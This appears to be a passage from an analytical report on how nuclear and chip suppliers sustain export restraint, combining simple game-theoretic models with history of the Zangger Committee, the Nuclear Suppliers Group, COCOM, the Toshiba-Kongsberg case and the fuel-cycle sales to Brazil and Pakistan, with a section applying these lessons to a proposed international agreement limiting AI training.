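But the supplier left outside earns 5 and suffers 3, for a net gain of 2. Joining would give it zero, so it free-rides. If the agreement required all three signatures, this supplier would sign, provided it believed the other two would otherwise sell. It might not believe that, because the other two would do better by going ahead without it than by selling.

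A lower threshold is therefore most useful when the outsiders are small or slow to expand and the danger grows with the quantity supplied. It helps little when a single reprocessing plant would give the buyer what it needs and an outsider can build one. The agreement then has to name the suppliers that can build such a plant, because a simple count could be met without them.

Two nuclear treaties, neither of them only about suppliers, show how much it matters which states must ratify before a treaty takes effect. The Non-Proliferation Treaty needed ratification by the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and any forty other signatories. It opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in March 1970, although France and China did not join until 1992. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by all 44 states on a fixed list. In a declassified DFAT briefing,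 Australian officials counted eight that had still to ratify: China, North Korea, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, Pakistan and the United States. Russia became the ninth when it withdrew its ratification in 2023. Requiring every important state to ratify prevents free-riding, but the test ban has still not taken effect after three decades.

### The Zangger Committee's parallel letters

The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids its members to supply certain equipment to states without nuclear weapons unless international inspectors can monitor the nuclear material involved. The rule applies to anything "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing that material. The treaty does not define this phrase, so a supplier that read it strictly could lose orders to one that read it loosely.

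A group of supplier states, later called the Zangger Committee after its Swiss chairman, Claude Zangger, began meeting informally to agree on a common reading of their obligations. Cumes (1972), in *Submission from Cumes to Bowen*, advised the Australian foreign minister that Australia should join. Cumes wrote that the group wanted no country to lose business by taking a stricter view of its obligations than others did. Membership would also let Australia check that its competitors were not demanding less of their customers than it did.

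The Zangger Committee (2026) dates its consensus on the rules to 1972, but members did not announce them until August 1974. They seem to have delayed partly because they were waiting for two major suppliers outside the group, the Soviet Union and France. In early 1973 they were hoping mainly for progress with the Soviet Union and were still discussing what to do about France, according to *Page 29 from FCO 551200* (2023), an archive's summary of a British diplomatic file. American and Soviet officials then met in February. The Soviet side preferred exchanging letters to negotiating with the whole group, but it accepted a few additions to the list of controlled items, according to *Pages 11-12 from FCO 551200* (2023).

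India's nuclear explosion in May 1974 made delay harder to defend. The following month, the Australian *Cablegram from Embassy in Vienna to Department of Foreign Affairs* (1974) reported that the United States saw no use in waiting any longer for the French. Britain wanted to give the new French government a chance to reply. The group eventually went ahead without France.

On 22 August, ten governments wrote to the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities. Their letters are in the IAEA's *Communication Received from Members Regarding the Export of Nuclear Material* (1974). Australia, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, Norway, the Soviet Union and the United States sent the same text. West Germany and the Netherlands, which had not yet ratified the treaty, left out the reference to it but attached the same two memoranda.

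Each government announced that it had "decided to act" in accordance with the memoranda, without making its policy conditional on anyone else's. The members had agreed the text together and sent their letters on the same day, so none had to go first, but afterwards each was bound only by its own declaration. The written commitments were therefore to parallel restraint. Any condition was political, and the letters did not specify the first of the five terms, whose conduct counts.

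The memoranda were much more precise about what suppliers had to do. They contained a "trigger list" of items that a government would export to states outside the treaty only if the recipient promised not to use the material for nuclear explosives and accepted IAEA inspection. The list excluded research reactors designed to produce no more than 100 grams of plutonium a year. It covered heavy water for reactors once shipments to one country contained more than 200 kilograms of deuterium in twelve months. It also covered whole reprocessing plants, but the only separate pieces of reprocessing equipment on it were the machines that chop up spent fuel and the tanks used to dissolve it. Even this precise list had gaps, and the members added more reprocessing equipment in 1985.

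The shared text also made equivalence fairly easy to judge, but each government kept the right to interpret the rules for itself. Within weeks, the United States and the Soviet Union had added comments, which the IAEA reproduced in *Communications Received from Members Regarding the Export of Nuclear Material* (1974). The United States noted that its supply agreements ruled out any nuclear explosive device, and said it would continue deliveries to the European Community although an inspection agreement there had not yet taken effect. The Soviet Union stressed the importance of completing that agreement quickly.

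To establish the facts, each member sent the others a confidential report every April on what it had exported, or licensed for export, to non-nuclear-weapon states outside the treaty. NTI's *Zangger Committee (ZAC)* describes the same system of annual reports.

The rules set no penalty for a breach. A history of the Committee in the IAEA's *Communications Received from Members Regarding the Export of Nuclear Material* (1990) describes the arrangements as unilateral and without status in international law. That probably made them easier to accept, especially for governments that distrusted each other, but it meant that other members could respond to a breach only on their own. Belgium, Italy and Switzerland belonged to the Committee but did not send the 1974 letter. They later told the IAEA that they would follow the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines instead.

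Starting the rules without France left an important exporter outside them. By March 1974 American officials had found the Committee's membership too narrow to deal with sensitive exports, according to the National Security Council Under Secretaries' Committee's *Action Plan for Implementing NSDM 235* (1974). In October they told Australian diplomats that a common export policy still depended heavily on French cooperation. France and China eventually joined, and the Committee now has 39 members.

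Suppliers used the same method in the early 1990s for goods with both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. The United States proposed that 27 countries exchange diplomatic notes at a meeting in Warsaw and aim to send their letters to the IAEA by 15 May, according to *Pages 25-28 from FCO 177/694* (2023).

### A draft agreement on advanced AI

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, and fear that AI much more capable than people could cause human extinction. The coalition would restrict the scale of AI training and ban research that leads towards such systems. Although the agreement would cover more than exports, limiting the scale of training also means controlling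 access to AI chips, because developers need thousands of them to train the largest models.

The United States and China would be the leading members, but they do not control the whole supply. American firms design most advanced AI chips, a Taiwanese firm manufactures most of them, and the factories need Dutch lithography machines. Taiwan or the Netherlands could weaken the limits by staying out and supplying customers outside the coalition. A smaller supplier of less critical equipment might matter much less, so a threshold that requires the essential suppliers to join would make more sense than one that requires a set number of countries.

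Members' obligations are clearer for training than for research. Governments can count the calculations used to train a model and apply the same limit everywhere, which also lets them check whether their restrictions are equivalent. The ban on dangerous research would cover work that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Researchers could disagree about whether a more efficient training method does either, and two governments could enforce the same wording very differently.

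Scher and colleagues make verification a key part of the agreement because the parties do not trust each other. The Zangger Committee's confidential self-reporting would be a poor model. An export licence shows where a chip was supposed to go, but inspectors would also need to know where each chip is and what it is used for, even if a firm sold it before the agreement began.

The penalty for a breach may be the hardest term to settle. A chip supplier can respond to a rival's sale by selling too. But if one country breaks the training limit and the others respond by lifting theirs, they bring about the danger they joined the agreement to prevent. A government that believes the danger is extreme would be reluctant to lift its limit, and a rival may know it. The coalition would need another penalty, such as cutting off the offender's chip supply while everyone else keeps to the limit.

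The restrictions would last until AI could be developed without the risks, so members would also have to agree on when that was the case. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. In the signing model, a government that judges the harm to be smaller than its share of the profit will not sign, however well the promise is written.

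## How repeated dealings, detection and retaliation keep restraint going

Suppliers rarely have anyone to enforce a promise not to sell, but they deal with the same few competitors for decades. If a government fills an order its rivals have refused, those rivals may not refuse the next one.

### The order repeated

Suppose the buyer in the one-order model keeps placing the same order, with no known end. Each filled order brings a profit of π to share and does each supplier a further harm of h. The suppliers all follow the same rule, which is to refuse until anyone has sold and to sell from then on.

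A supplier that keeps to the rule gets zero on every order. If it breaks the rule, it earns π − h on the order it fills alone, then π/n − h on every later order, when all n suppliers sell. The threat of general selling works only if general selling would leave the supplier worse off than restraint does:

h > π/n

The supplier must also care enough about later orders. Let δ, the discount factor, be the weight it gives the next order relative to the present one. It gives the order after that a weight of δ², and so on, and the weights on all later orders add up to δ/(1 − δ). The threat deters the supplier if its gain from selling alone once is no larger than its losses afterwards:

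π − h ≤ (h − π/n) × δ/(1 − δ)

Solving for δ gives

δ ≥ n(π − h) / ((n − 1)π)

Of the three suppliers with harms of 40, 12 and 6, and a profit of 10, only the third would gain by selling alone. It would make 4 on that order and lose about 2.7 on each later order. The formula gives (3 × 4)/(2 × 10), or 0.6, so the threat deters the third supplier if it values the next order at least 60 per cent as much as the present one. In the one-order model, it needed a payment or a binding promise to hold back.

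The discount factor, δ, reflects both impatience and doubt about whether trade will continue. If a government gives next year a weight of 0.95 but sees only a 60 per cent chance that the buyer will order again, its δ is 0.57, which is too low to sustain restraint.

Rivals may also be slow to find out. If the third supplier can fill L orders before the others respond, restraint holds only if δᴸ is at least 0.6. With δ at 0.9, δᴸ is 0.66 for four orders and 0.59 for five, so restraint can survive a delay of four orders but not five.

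### Why more suppliers need not make restraint harder

A price-fixing cartel becomes harder to hold together as it grows. Each member's share of the cartel's profit shrinks, while a member that undercuts the others can still take the whole market. If the punishment is a price war that wipes out everyone's profit, a cartel of n members can hold only if δ, the weight each member gives next period's profit relative to this period's, is at least 1 − 1/n.

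Restraint works differently because suppliers earn nothing from the buyer while it lasts, so the gain from selling alone stays at π − h however many suppliers there are. But if restraint collapses, a larger group splits the same profit more ways, so each supplier has more to lose. The table shows the lowest δ at which the threat works when the profit is 10.

| | 2 suppliers | 3 suppliers | 5 suppliers | 10 suppliers |
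|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier with a harm of 6 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Supplier with a harm of 4 | Never works | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Supplier with a harm of 2 | Never works | Never works | Never works | 0.89 |
| Member of a price-fixing cartel | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

A supplier with a low harm is a much bigger problem for restraint than a large group. If a fourth supplier with a harm of 2 joined the original three, it would sell however patient it was, because its share of general selling would be worth 2.5, more than the harm. The better reasons to worry about a growing group are that it is more likely to include such a supplier and that its members have more rivals to watch, which may slow detection.

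### Grim trigger and tit-for-tat

Game theorists call the rule in this model a *grim trigger*, because one sale ends restraint for good. Under *tit-for-tat*, a milder rule, a supplier refuses the first order and then does whatever its rival did last time.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod tested such rules in two computer tournaments, which he describes in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). The submitted programs played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs, and tit-for-tat won both tournaments. In the first, grim trigger scored lowest of the programs that never defected first. It could not return to cooperation after a single defection, even with an opponent that would have cooperated again.

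The programs played in pairs, so each could punish one opponent without affecting its other matches. Retaliation is harder for suppliers, because a supplier that sells to punish one rival also harms all its other rivals.

Tit-for-tat also works badly when suppliers make mistakes. Suppose two suppliers with harms of 6 both follow it, and one wrongly believes the other has sold. It retaliates by selling the next order. Its rival retaliates by selling the order after that, while the first goes back to refusing, and they keep taking turns to sell. Each gets 4 when it sells alone and −6 when its rival does, an average of −1 per order. They would get the same average if both sold every time, since the buyer gets every order either way.

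### Punishment without a culprit

Edward Green and Robert Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984) models a cartel whose members agree to limit output but cannot see how much their rivals produce. They see only the market price, which falls if someone cheats but also if demand is weak, so they cannot tell which caused a low price. The firms can still sustain the cartel by competing for a fixed period whenever the price falls below a certain level, then going back to limiting output.

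If the threat of a price war works, no firm cheats, and every price war that occurs is a response to weak demand. The firms know this, but they have to fight the price war anyway, because each would start to cheat if low prices went unpunished.

Suppliers of critical inputs face similar uncertainty. When a buyer turns out to have a machine that everyone refused to sell it, suppliers may not know whether a rival sold it secretly, a smuggler supplied it, or the buyer's own engineers built it.

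Suppose that after each order, the three suppliers have a 50 per cent chance of receiving alarming intelligence if one of them sold, and a 10 per cent chance if none did. After an alarm, all three sell for a fixed period. Selling secretly raises the chance of an alarm by 40 percentage points, so to deter the supplier with a harm of 6, which would gain 4 by cheating, the period must be long enough for it to lose at least 10. That takes eleven orders if δ is 0.9. False alarms come once every ten orders on average. So even if nobody cheats, the suppliers typically refuse about ten orders, fill the next eleven, and start again, which gives the buyer about half of what it wants.

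Suppose better intelligence lets the suppliers detect 90 per cent of secret sales, with false alarms only 1 per cent of the time. Three orders of general selling are then enough to sustain restraint, and the buyer gets about 3 per cent of its orders.

### Whether suppliers would carry out the threat

General selling hurts the suppliers that care most about restraint. The supplier with a harm of 40 would lose 36.7 on every order to punish a rival for gaining 4. If the offender apologised and promised to stop, this supplier would do much better by accepting. The offender can foresee that, so it may not take the threat seriously.

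The model also assumes that every order does new harm. That is reasonable for chipmaking machines, but a state may need only one reprocessing plant, and the supplier cannot take it back. Further sales to that state would then add little harm, and the supplier that broke restraint would get its share of the profit from them. To punish that supplier, the others would have to threaten to sell reprocessing plants to a different buyer that it fears, and they would probably fear that buyer too.

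Orders for nuclear plants are also rare. A supplier whose δ is 0.9 when orders come a year apart has a δ of only 0.59 when they come five years apart, just below the 0.6 that the third supplier needs.

An unusually large order can also tempt a supplier to abandon restraint. With yearly orders and a δ of 0.9, the third supplier would lose a total of 24 if restraint collapsed. It gains 4 if it alone fills an ordinary order, so it can resist an order up to six times the usual size, provided profit and harm grow in proportion to the order. With a larger order, the immediate gain would exceed its later losses.

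Governments often retaliate against a supplier that breaks restraint by restricting other trade with it. In 1982, for instance, the United States penalised European companies that supplied equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Such a penalty gives a dangerous buyer nothing, and a government can adjust its size to the offence. But it works only if the offender depends on trade with the country imposing it. That country's own importers and customers also bear part of the cost.

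### From a refused licence to the no-undercut rule

Other suppliers can retaliate only if they learn in time who sold what. In the late 1970s nuclear suppliers had no regular way to share that information.

By 1976 Britain had indications that Pakistan was trying to buy inverters, which can supply the high-frequency current enrichment centrifuges need. Inverters also have ordinary industrial uses, and nuclear export controls did not cover them. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025) uses British archives to describe how long the response took. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) held its last full meeting of the decade in September 1977. Pakistan had working centrifuges by 1978. In October of that year an official at Britain's Department of Trade, still worried about the effect on ordinary trade, reluctantly accepted controls on inverters and urged the government to persuade other countries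 to follow. Britain listed five countries that it believed made suitable inverters and six more that might, and approached each one individually.

Stewart thinks the NSG would probably have become a key forum for such controls if it had gone on meeting. That is plausible for goods of this kind, but less clear in this case. Britain avoided the group partly because the Soviet Union belonged to it and British officials did not want to give Moscow an opening in Pakistan. France also preferred informal approaches.

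The group resumed meeting in 1991, after the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme, and in 1992 it adopted rules for *dual-use* goods, which have both nuclear and other uses. The process begins when a government refuses an export licence. Each member makes its own licensing decisions, and the group has no power to decide on an application, according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026).

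When a government refuses an export licence, only that government, the exporter and, usually, the buyer know about it unless the government tells others. The buyer can then try another country. Records of refusals also omit orders that a firm turned down before applying for a licence. If an exporter describes its goods falsely, officials may approve a sale they would otherwise have refused.

A *denial notice* is a report to other suppliers that a government has refused a licence. *Reforming Nuclear Export Controls* (Anthony, Ahlström and Fedchenko, 2007) quotes a 1992 memorandum in which members undertook to send these notices promptly. Under an older version of the rules, the *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology*, licensing officers should consider whether another transfer to the same customer has been refused. They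 would often have no way of knowing this without denial notices.

Notices circulated slowly at first. Members' complaints led to a computerised system, and the United States now runs the group's information-sharing network.

A denial notice covers only attempted purchases that a government has stopped, so if a member approves a sale that nobody has refused before, the others receive no notice. The Zangger Committee's annual returns, described in the NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026), list approved exports, but members receive them only each April, when the goods may already have arrived.

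The duty to consult covers any transfer "essentially identical" to one that another member has refused. The government that refused can explain what it knows about the buyer, and the other can explain why its own case is different. This could clear up a mistaken suspicion before anyone retaliates. But a buyer can change the specification or order through a front company, and officials may not realise that the two orders are really the same.

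The notice and the duty to consult make up the *no-undercut rule*. A member may still go ahead with the sale after consulting, but it should then tell the whole group, so the rule prevents only secret undercutting.

Early warning can still remove the incentive to sell. In the repeated-order model, the third supplier gains 4, a profit of 10 less a harm of 6, because it fills one order alone before the others respond. If they learn of its plan in time to compete for that order, its expected profit falls to a third, or 3.3, which is less than the harm. But this works only if the other suppliers are willing to compete, and those with the most to fear from the buyer may not be.

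The duty was looser for the specifically nuclear items on the NSG's trigger list. Anthony and colleagues report that in 1992 members were urged only to inform one another, and consult if appropriate, when they intended to approve or refuse such a transfer.

It is hard to tell how often the no-undercut rule has stopped a sale, because the Nuclear Suppliers Group keeps its discussions confidential. The group reports that almost all refusals have involved countries with nuclear activities closed to international inspectors. Members already have a common policy against most nuclear exports to such countries, so they may seldom have needed the rule to settle a serious disagreement.

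### The Wassenaar Arrangement and COCOM

The Wassenaar Arrangement, set up in 1996, coordinates export controls on conventional weapons and dual-use goods, including advanced lithography machines. Its members report refusals to one another, but a refusal does not oblige other members to refuse or even to consult. If a member approves a sale essentially identical to one that another member refused in the previous three years, it has up to 60 days to tell the group, by which time the exporter may have shipped the goods.

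Its predecessor, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), was much stricter. COCOM restricted Western exports to the Soviet Union and other communist countries from 1950 to 1994. Its members were most of the NATO countries and Japan, with Australia joining late. They agreed on lists of embargoed goods, and a government generally needed every other member's consent to make an exception for a listed item. According to Stewart, French officials told Britain in 1975 that they did not want a similar body for nuclear technology.

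| Body | What members report | Duty before making a sale that another member refused | Can one member block another's sale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zangger Committee | Exports and licences to certain countries, each April | None | No |
| NSG rules for dual-use goods | Refusals, and later approvals of the same sale | Consult the member that refused | No |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Refusals, and later approvals of the same sale within 60 days | None | No |
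| COCOM | Proposed exceptions to the embargo | Obtain every member's consent | Yes |

COCOM members could veto only sales that reached the committee. The committee had no inspectors and relied on each government to examine applications from its own exporters.

### Toshiba and Kongsberg

In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, agreed to sell four large milling machines to the Soviet Union. The machines could shape ship propellers very precisely by controlling movement along nine axes. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms manufacturer, supplied the computer controls. COCOM's rules prohibited the sale, so Toshiba Machine told the Japanese authorities that it was exporting a simpler machine, and Kongsberg similarly misled the Norwegian authorities. The first machines reached a Leningrad shipyard around the end of 1982. Toshiba Machine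 sold the Soviet Union four smaller propeller-milling machines in 1984.

Both governments accepted the false descriptions, so neither refused a licence or asked COCOM for an exception, and the other members had nothing to veto. A former employee of a Japanese trading company involved in the deal reported it to COCOM in late 1985. Toshiba Machine denied the allegation when Japanese officials questioned it, and the officials did not pursue the matter seriously until the United States pressed them. Japanese police made arrests in May 1987.

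Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year. A Tokyo court later fined the company and gave two employees suspended prison sentences. The chairman and president of its parent company, Toshiba, resigned, although Toshiba denied knowing about the sales. In the Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act of 1988, Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years, with some exceptions. It also barred both parent companies from most US government contracts for the same period.

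American officials said the machines had helped the Soviet navy make quieter propellers, making its submarines harder to track. How much difference they made is disputed, because Soviet submarines had been getting quieter before the machines arrived. But nobody could take the machines back or undo what Soviet engineers had learned from them.

The United States responded by restricting the companies' access to the American market, which was worth far more to Toshiba than the Soviet order. Retaliating in kind, by selling American milling machines to the Soviet Union, would have made the damage worse. The penalties were severe enough to make other exporters take notice, but they came more than five years after the first delivery.

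Detection was also unreliable. Norwegian police reported in 1987 that companies in other COCOM countries had made similar sales to the Soviet Union in the 1970s. If only one secret sale in four is detected, the penalty must exceed 16 to outweigh a gain of 4, and a delayed penalty must be larger still.

### When exposing a violation encourages more

Public penalties reveal that someone has broken the rules. This exposure can shame the offender and reassure others that cheats get caught, but Carnegie and Carson (2018) argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that it can also lead to further violations in two ways. A country that learns its neighbour is building nuclear weapons may want its own for protection. Countries that discover violations are common may conclude that they would face little punishment for their own.

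The model has three states: one that may violate the rules, one that may follow its example, and an enforcer that has better intelligence and can punish the violator. The enforcer does better to keep a violation secret only if it cannot make the violator stop and publicity would provoke another violation. Otherwise, it should publicise the violation. Even when secrecy is the better choice, it works only while the state that might follow is unsure what has happened. If that state already knows how badly the violator wants weapons and how little the enforcer can do, it will work out that a violation has occurred.

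Carnegie and Carson used declassified American documents to compare the model with how the United States handled 13 secret nuclear programmes. They found that the United States concealed what it knew in five cases: Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa, and Iraq before 1990. It shared or publicised its information in the other eight, including Iraq after 1990.

By 1969, American officials had concluded that Israel had a nuclear weapon and that they could not make it give the weapon up. They worried that Arab states would seek weapons of their own or Soviet nuclear protection, and that other countries would be less willing to sign the new Non-Proliferation Treaty. Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". That September, President Nixon and the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, reached an understanding to keep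 the weapons secret.

South Korea was different because it depended on the United States for its defence and much of its trade. When American officials discovered its weapons programme in 1975, they quietly consulted potential nuclear suppliers and leaked information to the press. South Korea suspended its talks on buying a reprocessing plant in January 1976. In the third case, Brazil, American officials did not expect the country to give way, but they publicised its programme because they thought other countries were unlikely to copy it.

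The pattern matches the model, and some of the documents show officials reasoning this way. But there are only 13 cases, and the evidence is about why American officials kept secrets, not whether publicity would have caused more countries to seek weapons. Washington may also have kept secrets to protect its friends. Carnegie and Carson reply that India and Iraq were not American allies, though they accept that this explanation has some merit for Pakistan.

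These cases are about countries seeking weapons, but news of a secret sale could discourage suppliers in much the same way. With one rival, the government with a harm of 12 will hold back only if it is at least 71 per cent confident that the rival will too. If such news lowers its confidence from 80 to 60 per cent, it will sell. Private consultation carries less of this risk, because the suppliers involved can deal with a suspected sale before the rest lose confidence.

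If suppliers suspect that a well-informed government hides the violations it cannot reverse, they can no longer treat its silence as evidence that others are complying. Carnegie and Carson suggest that an international body with less freedom to withhold information could reassure suppliers more. But it would also have to reveal violations that nobody could reverse, including those most likely to provoke further violations.

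## How nuclear suppliers tied their restraint on enrichment and reprocessing together

In early 1974, France was the nuclear exporter that most worried the others. It had refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, stayed out of the Zangger Committee and decided on sales case by case. It had promised to behave as if it were a party to the treaty, but no one could enforce that promise.

On 25 March the National Security Council Under Secretaries' Committee, an interagency group in Washington, described how France could weaken other suppliers' restraint. Some Zangger Committee members had said that they would finally accept its list of controlled exports only if France did. Suppliers might also ignore the list if they thought France would sell the same items without inspection. At worst, the arrangement could collapse. Members of the European Community had also agreed not to restrict trade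 with one another, so they might have no right to make France promise not to re-export what they sold it.

The officials also wanted to control enrichment technology, which the list left out because the treaty's export clause covers only materials and equipment. Suppliers would preferably transfer it only to plants owned by several countries, and only to states that had signed the treaty. Where feasible, the buyer would promise not to make highly enriched uranium. The United States would accept the same limits, which would change little for it because it already followed most of them. The officials noted that equal terms abroad could also keep American firms from losing orders, as other suppliers suspected.

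### Bringing France in

India's nuclear explosion in May 1974 made the matter urgent. Kissinger chose a discreet meeting of the leading exporters over a large public conference. He told his staff that August that no new nuclear power would threaten the United States before it threatened fifty other countries, and that those countries should share the work of stopping it.

The replies to the American invitations depended on one another. By December, Britain, Canada and the Soviet Union had agreed to attend. West Germany would come "if all key suppliers" did, which meant France. Japan had not replied. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) reports that American officials thought neither West Germany nor Japan was likely to join without France. A French refusal could therefore have left the group without three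 of its seven intended members.

French diplomats feared that countries without nuclear industries would see the group as a cartel. They also expected the other suppliers to isolate France and press it to accept policies it disliked. Kissinger's advisers thought France had reasons to take part anyway. It was investing in enrichment plants, which would lose customers if other countries built their own, and it needed American highly enriched uranium for its civilian programme. The French records are closed, so it is hard to say which of these reasons mattered. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing was also more worried about the spread of nuclear weapons than Washington knew at the time.

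The French foreign minister asked for assurances, and on 18 April 1975 Kissinger told the French ambassador that the group would decide by consensus, that its decisions would not affect contracts suppliers had already signed, and that its meetings would be informal and confidential. He then confirmed this in a letter. The seven governments met in London a week later.

Deciding by consensus made it safe for France to join, because the others could not outvote it, but it limited the group to what its least willing member would accept. French officials had predicted that the result would be the lowest common denominator, and George Vest, the State Department official in charge of the talks, replied that this was "the nature of such activities". In the signing model, a supplier can only accept or decline a fixed promise, but these suppliers could also change the promise, and they weakened it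 until everyone would sign.

### The 1975 guidelines

Canada wanted suppliers to export only to countries that opened all their nuclear facilities to inspectors, a condition known as *full-scope safeguards*. France was willing to require inspection only of what it had supplied and of material produced with it. France, which had not accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty itself, argued that demanding more would impose the treaty's obligations on countries that had not accepted them.

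Stewart reports that in September 1975 British officials believed four of the seven suppliers favoured the Canadian rule and two others would accept it if France did. The American proposals of 1974 had included much the same idea, but Kissinger now stayed out of the argument to avoid isolating France. Britain looked for a compromise but found none that both sides would accept. France would agree only to consider the question again later.

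The group completed its guidelines that November. A buyer had to promise not to make nuclear explosives, to protect its nuclear material against theft, and to accept international inspection of what it bought. If it bought an enrichment plant, it could not enrich uranium above 20 per cent without the supplier's consent. The list of controlled items now covered technology too, including the know-how to run a gas centrifuge plant, which uses spinning machines to separate uranium isotopes.

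Members promised only to exercise "restraint" in deciding whether to sell enrichment and reprocessing plants. They also agreed to encourage buyers to give the supplier or several countries a role in running the plant, an arrangement the United States had wanted to make compulsory. A government could sell a plant with strict conditions and still say it had shown restraint. Members agreed to consult on sensitive cases, but the guidelines did not let them block one another's sales.

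Vest told Kissinger that the guidelines had closed many loopholes and put France and West Germany on record as restricting sensitive technology. He also warned that the guidelines could not stop a country from developing the technology on its own, as Brazil and Pakistan later did.

### The sales to Brazil and Pakistan

A country that buys a power reactor needs fuel for decades. American firms had long been able to promise it, but in 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission announced that it could take no more enrichment orders for reactors sold after that year. A buyer now had a commercial reason to want its own enrichment plant, and a European reactor firm that could offer one had an advantage over its American competitors.

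In June 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil between two and eight reactors, together with enrichment and reprocessing technology. According to Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* (2012), no earlier sale had included the whole fuel cycle. The reactors were worth between $2 billion and $8 billion, depending on how many Brazil bought, and West Germany would also receive a fifth of the uranium found in Brazil. The United States had already turned down Brazil's requests for enrichment technology, and the CIA later concluded that Brazil had chosen West Germany mainly because it would provide an enrichment plant.

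Brazil's military government wanted energy, prestige and a nuclear programme that would overtake Argentina's. West Germany was in a recession, and Brazil's order was expected to bring work to 300 companies. The United States did little to outweigh these large benefits. President Ford and Kissinger met Chancellor Helmut Schmidt three times in 1975 without raising the sale. Shortly before the West German foreign minister signed the contract, Kissinger even told him that the inspection terms satisfied Washington.

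Lower-level American pressure did improve those terms. Inspectors would have access to any other Brazilian plant that used the German know-how, and Germans would help run the enrichment project. President Carter, who took office in January 1977, tried harder to stop the sale and sent Vice President Walter Mondale to Bonn. But Schmidt had committed himself publicly, and in April West Germany confirmed that it would go ahead.

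West Germany delivered much less than it had offered. Its enrichment process, which forces uranium gas through curved nozzles, performed poorly, and Brazil put off the reprocessing plant indefinitely because of the cost. Only one of the eight reactors was running a quarter of a century later. Meanwhile, Brazil learned to enrich uranium in its own secret programme.

Pakistan had been negotiating with a French company for reprocessing technology since 1973. The country had only one power reactor, supplied by Canada, and so no obvious civilian need for a reprocessing plant. An American official told Kissinger that the prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, wanted to build a bomb. French officials defended the sale by pointing out that they had tightened its inspection terms.

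The United States first put pressure on Pakistan, the buyer. Ford wrote to Bhutto in March 1976 asking him to reconsider, and that August the administration offered 100 A-7 attack aircraft if Pakistan gave up the plant. Bhutto refused. Pakistan had lost a war to India in 1971, India had since tested a nuclear device, and Pakistan doubted that Washington would defend it. Kissinger withheld the aircraft but not all military aid. The Carter administration ended development aid in 1977 because of the French contract.

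France then proposed a different process that would leave the plutonium mixed with uranium, making it less useful for weapons. Pakistan rejected it, and in May 1978 France told Washington that it was cancelling the sale, although its engineers had reportedly handed over most of the plant's designs by then. Pakistan turned to centrifuges, a route to a bomb that was already open. The American and French refusals had closed the plutonium route and perhaps delayed Pakistan.

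Brazil and Pakistan responded differently to American policy because they wanted the plants for different reasons. An assured supply of cheap fuel might have changed Brazil's choice of reactor firm, but it would have done little for Bhutto, who wanted plutonium.

### Senator Ribicoff's plan to share the reactor market

In a 1976 article held at the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, Senator Ribicoff argued for dividing the world reactor market among suppliers. He doubted that inspectors could detect a diversion of nuclear material in time, so he wanted to keep fuel-cycle plants out of national control, no matter how good the inspection terms were.

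He then argued that buyers could do without the plants. Reactors would probably not need plutonium as fuel for at least ten to twenty years, so reprocessing served no present commercial purpose. Buyers did need enriched uranium, but suppliers could provide it from large plants under multinational ownership. Buyers would return their spent fuel for storage under international control and receive an equivalent amount of low-enriched uranium in exchange for the plutonium left inside.

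But France and West Germany could lose reactor orders if suppliers offered fuel instead of enrichment and reprocessing plants, because cheap fuel was the American selling point. Ribicoff concluded that the suppliers should agree in advance how many reactors each would sell.

He considered several ways of doing this. Suppliers could divide the world into regions, but demand varied widely between regions, and the division would remind developing countries of imperial spheres of influence. Each supplier could sell a different type and size of reactor, but only large reactors of about 1,000 megawatts were economical, so there was too little variety to divide among them. He preferred to guarantee each supplier a minimum number of sales. Buyers would place orders through the IAEA, stating which reactor they wanted, and the suppliers would allocate the orders in batches.

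The difficulty was the size of each quota. If quotas were based on manufacturing capacity, the United States would get about half the market. It had also won four of the eight firm export orders of 1975, while West Germany had won three and Switzerland one. But West Germany had provisional commitments for up to eight more reactors and France for two. If all of these became firm orders, the American share would fall to four out of eighteen, or 22 per cent. Ribicoff accepted a smaller share for the United States, but this was a lot to ask of American manufacturers, whose orders at home had fallen from 27 in 1974 to seven in 1975.

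He answered three objections:

- **American antitrust law forbids competitors to divide a market.** Ribicoff thought that a treaty approved by the Senate, or an agreement approved by Congress, would probably protect the companies. A private arrangement made at the president's request might not.
- **Other suppliers would refuse.** He replied that European governments were used to managed markets. Westinghouse and General Electric also licensed designs to European reactor makers and owned shares in some of them, so they could earn money from components even when a European firm won the order.
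- **Developing countries would refuse to buy from a cartel.** Ribicoff asked where else they would go, and proposed to win them over with cheap fuel. Suppliers would cut a customer off only for a nuclear violation, and would put off reprocessing at home as well.

In the one-order model, his plan works by reducing π, the profit from selling a dangerous plant. Part of that profit comes from the reactor orders that the plant helps to win. Once a quota guarantees those orders, a supplier that refuses to sell the plant loses only the profit on the plant itself. This is neater than paying suppliers to refuse, because it removes much of the incentive to sell, rather than offering more money not to.

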